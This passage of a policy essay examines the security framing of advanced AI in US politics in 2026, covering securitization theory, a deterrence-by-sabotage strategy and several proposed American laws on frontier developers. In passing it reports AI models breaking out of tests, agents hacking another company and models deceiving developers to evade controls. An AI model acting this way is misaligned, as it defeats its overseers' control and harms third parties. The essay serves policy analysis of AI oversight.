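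The White House extended the security framing further in October 2026 by creating a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, in charge of setting up incident reporting. By December it had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the administration's change of attitude to Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April, before which officials had dismissed such concerns for months. The administration had used the language of security since 2025, so that language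 alone had not been enough to make it examine American models.

### What securitization theory adds

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They were more interested in what happens when somebody calls something a security threat than in whether the threat is real. A speaker, usually one with some authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or skipping the usual procedure. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim, and until it accepts, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

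The theory helps distinguish cases that look alike. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic fits it closely, since he declared a threat and used that declaration to avoid the normal procedure for barring a contractor. One court rejected the claim and another accepted it. The Chip Security Act fits less well. Its sponsors talk about an existential contest with China, but the bill has gone through hearings, amendments and votes like any other.

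Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency treatment cuts debate short and strengthens whoever declares the emergency. That is a reason to be cautious about calling something a security issue, but it doesn't rule it out. If nobody in government takes an issue seriously, leaving it to ordinary politics doesn't give it the benefit of calm debate, because nobody there is debating it.

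Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to China in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), arguing that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind its AI plans. On his account, the framing speeds up AI development, the opposite of what safety advocates want from it.

Securitization theory doesn't specify who or what the threat is. An advocate can name a foreign army, a thief or an American company's own model, and much of the disagreement about the security framing is over which of these threats officials will think is meant.

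### The case for the framing

The best-known argument for treating advanced AI as a security matter is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

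"Superintelligence Strategy" centres on deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state races to build superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it, because the state could dominate them if it succeeds and may destroy them along with itself if it loses control of the system. The rivals could begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs, attack its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expects this will not try. The paper argues that something like this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities.

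The rest of the strategy combines nonproliferation with competitiveness. Governments would protect model weights, require safeguards on models, and track AI chips much as they track fissile material. The Center for AI Safety's chip campaign follows from the proposal to track chips. But the strategy also constrains the United States, since an American crash programme would be as legitimate a target as a Chinese one.

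Deterrence of this kind depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. That is harder with AI than with missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because a better training method may leave no visible sign. If AI does most of the research, the decisive stretch might also last only weeks, leaving little time to escalate carefully from spying to sabotage. A government might wait until only the most violent options were left, or misread the signs and bomb a harmless project.

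The paper shows, however, that loss of control can be presented to a defence ministry as a foreign threat. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND took a similar approach in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which lists artificial entities with their own agency alongside new weapons and shifts in power between states.

There are also practical arguments for securitization, since security agencies can do things that a standards office can't. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw two models in a day, which CAISI probably couldn't have done with voluntary guidelines. Companies also need help from intelligence services to protect their model weights from the best foreign spies. A security framing can win Republican votes as well. Republicans who would not sponsor a bill about bias joined every Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee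 in voting to track chips.

The funding argument is weaker, because the British institute got its £100 million when it was a safety body, and security agencies can spend large sums on AI without funding safeguards.

### Objections and replies

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the most direct attack on racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the race is self-defeating if, as its supporters usually claim, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In that case, a rival might start a war to prevent it, developers might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

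They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let mutual restraint be worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, then

restraint is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

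Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, that is, when *p* is above one half. The race will start if each side becomes convinced that the other is racing, even if neither side's interests change.

Rhetoric matters for that reason. Every speech about winning the AI arms race lowers *p* a little on the other side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's leaders were in an all-out race for superintelligence, and that Americans who claimed they were risked causing one.

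Supporters of the framing can reply that *p* also depends on verification, because a government that can locate chips and detect large training runs has less need to assume the worst. They can add that Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones regardless of Beijing's intentions. This reply is a good argument for verification, but it doesn't support politicians who use China as a reason to move faster.

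Secrecy is another common complaint. In August 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Gillibrand sits on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, so the complaint did not reflect hostility to secrecy in general. The NSA has good reason to keep the contents of its hacking tests from attackers, but that does not justify hiding which companies must undergo them.

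The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It expected attention to shift towards using the most advanced models in defence, where the models' vulnerabilities would threaten national security. A defender of the partnership could answer that armies are adopting these models anyway and someone competent should test them first, but that argument holds only while the testers can still reject a model.

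Critics also worry that a government looking for foreign threats will neglect failures at home. The US government did roughly that for most of 2025, and the long delay in fixing old American bombs is a discouraging precedent. But advocates who pitch control of foreigners can also push for safety rules at home. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined other groups in a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards on American developers. The letter cites loss-of-control incidents, calls the risks "plausibly existential", and mentions national security in only one sentence. The Action Fund's earlier campaign page for chip tracking did not mention domestic standards, loss-of-control incidents or existential risk.

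The remaining objection is that treating AI as a national contest makes cooperation harder. The international network of safety institutes, which began meeting in 2024, continued after the renamings but dropped "safety" from its own title in December 2025. China had never been a member. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that enemies negotiated most nuclear arms control, and did so because they feared each other. The American record gives them some support, though those talks came after many years, when tens of thousands of warheads had already been built.

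### Bills that bind American companies

If the security framing always spared domestic developers, Congress should not have been writing the bills it had before it in December 2026.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, just after an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The bill's summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Although the official running the system would be called the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the bill's duties cover misalignment and fall on American companies.

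Its sponsors combined arguments about safety with arguments about competing with other countries. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that the escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" and that guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Representative Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, promised protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pushed for rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

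Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors without much human help. It also drops the July bill's limits on state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three.

Anthropic's Amodei published a plan of his own in November under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

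| Proposal | What American developers would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Write risk frameworks, report incidents and undergo checks by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model, after checks by independent organisations | No release without approval |
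| SAFE AI Act | Host government evaluators, meet binding standards, accept liability for models' unintended acts against third parties, and obey any limits on how fast capabilities grow | Commerce Secretary could block release, with emergency powers to halt a model |
| Amodei's plan | Assess risks, accept outside testing and evaluators inside the company, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Government could block risky training |

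The SAFE AI Act would make CAISI a regulator of AI developers, although Lutnick renamed the centre to free innovators from regulation. The act's limits on growth are its most unusual part. CAISI could cap either the growth in capabilities or the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

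The legislation's sponsors hardly use the control framing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies' models were breaking out of tests and hacking other firms. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said in the same release that developers should show they had "done their homework". Jacobs listed national security among the things at risk, but none of the three sponsors mentioned China.

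Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, had made a similar argument in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and compared the moment to Congress's failure to regulate social media. He also mentioned national security, alongside the economy and everyday life.

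His licensing system would put existing practice into law. In June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalised government approval for the release of frontier models. The administration talked mainly about security, but it had already restricted American developers without a statute defining when it could do so.

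David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit Anthropic. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October, gave critics some grounds for the charge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November plan is considerably tougher and would also delay Anthropic's own products, though a waiting period hurts the leading company less if its competitors have to wait as well. Amodei opposes a general pause.

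Other lawmakers have proposed letting a security department shut down AI models. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

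These bills disprove the claim that security language always protects American companies, but measures aimed at foreign actors still get through first. The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect in November, and the defence bill includes chip tracking, while no domestic proposal has become law. It is also doubtful that the security framing produced the domestic bills, since their sponsors mostly cite escapes and hacks by American models. Those incidents might have prompted the same bills even if nobody had mentioned China.

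The next Congress may be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which is still short of the 60 votes that most Senate legislation needs. California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report for Governor Gavin Newsom that recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and says the governor-elect has promised to start work on it in January. California has no army or intelligence service to persuade, and its proposals would apply directly to the companies based there.

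Timing may matter more than framing. If the SAFE AI Act became law on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, but some forecasters think recursive self-improvement could arrive by the summer of 2027. Until those measures took effect, the government would have to rely mainly on the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model.
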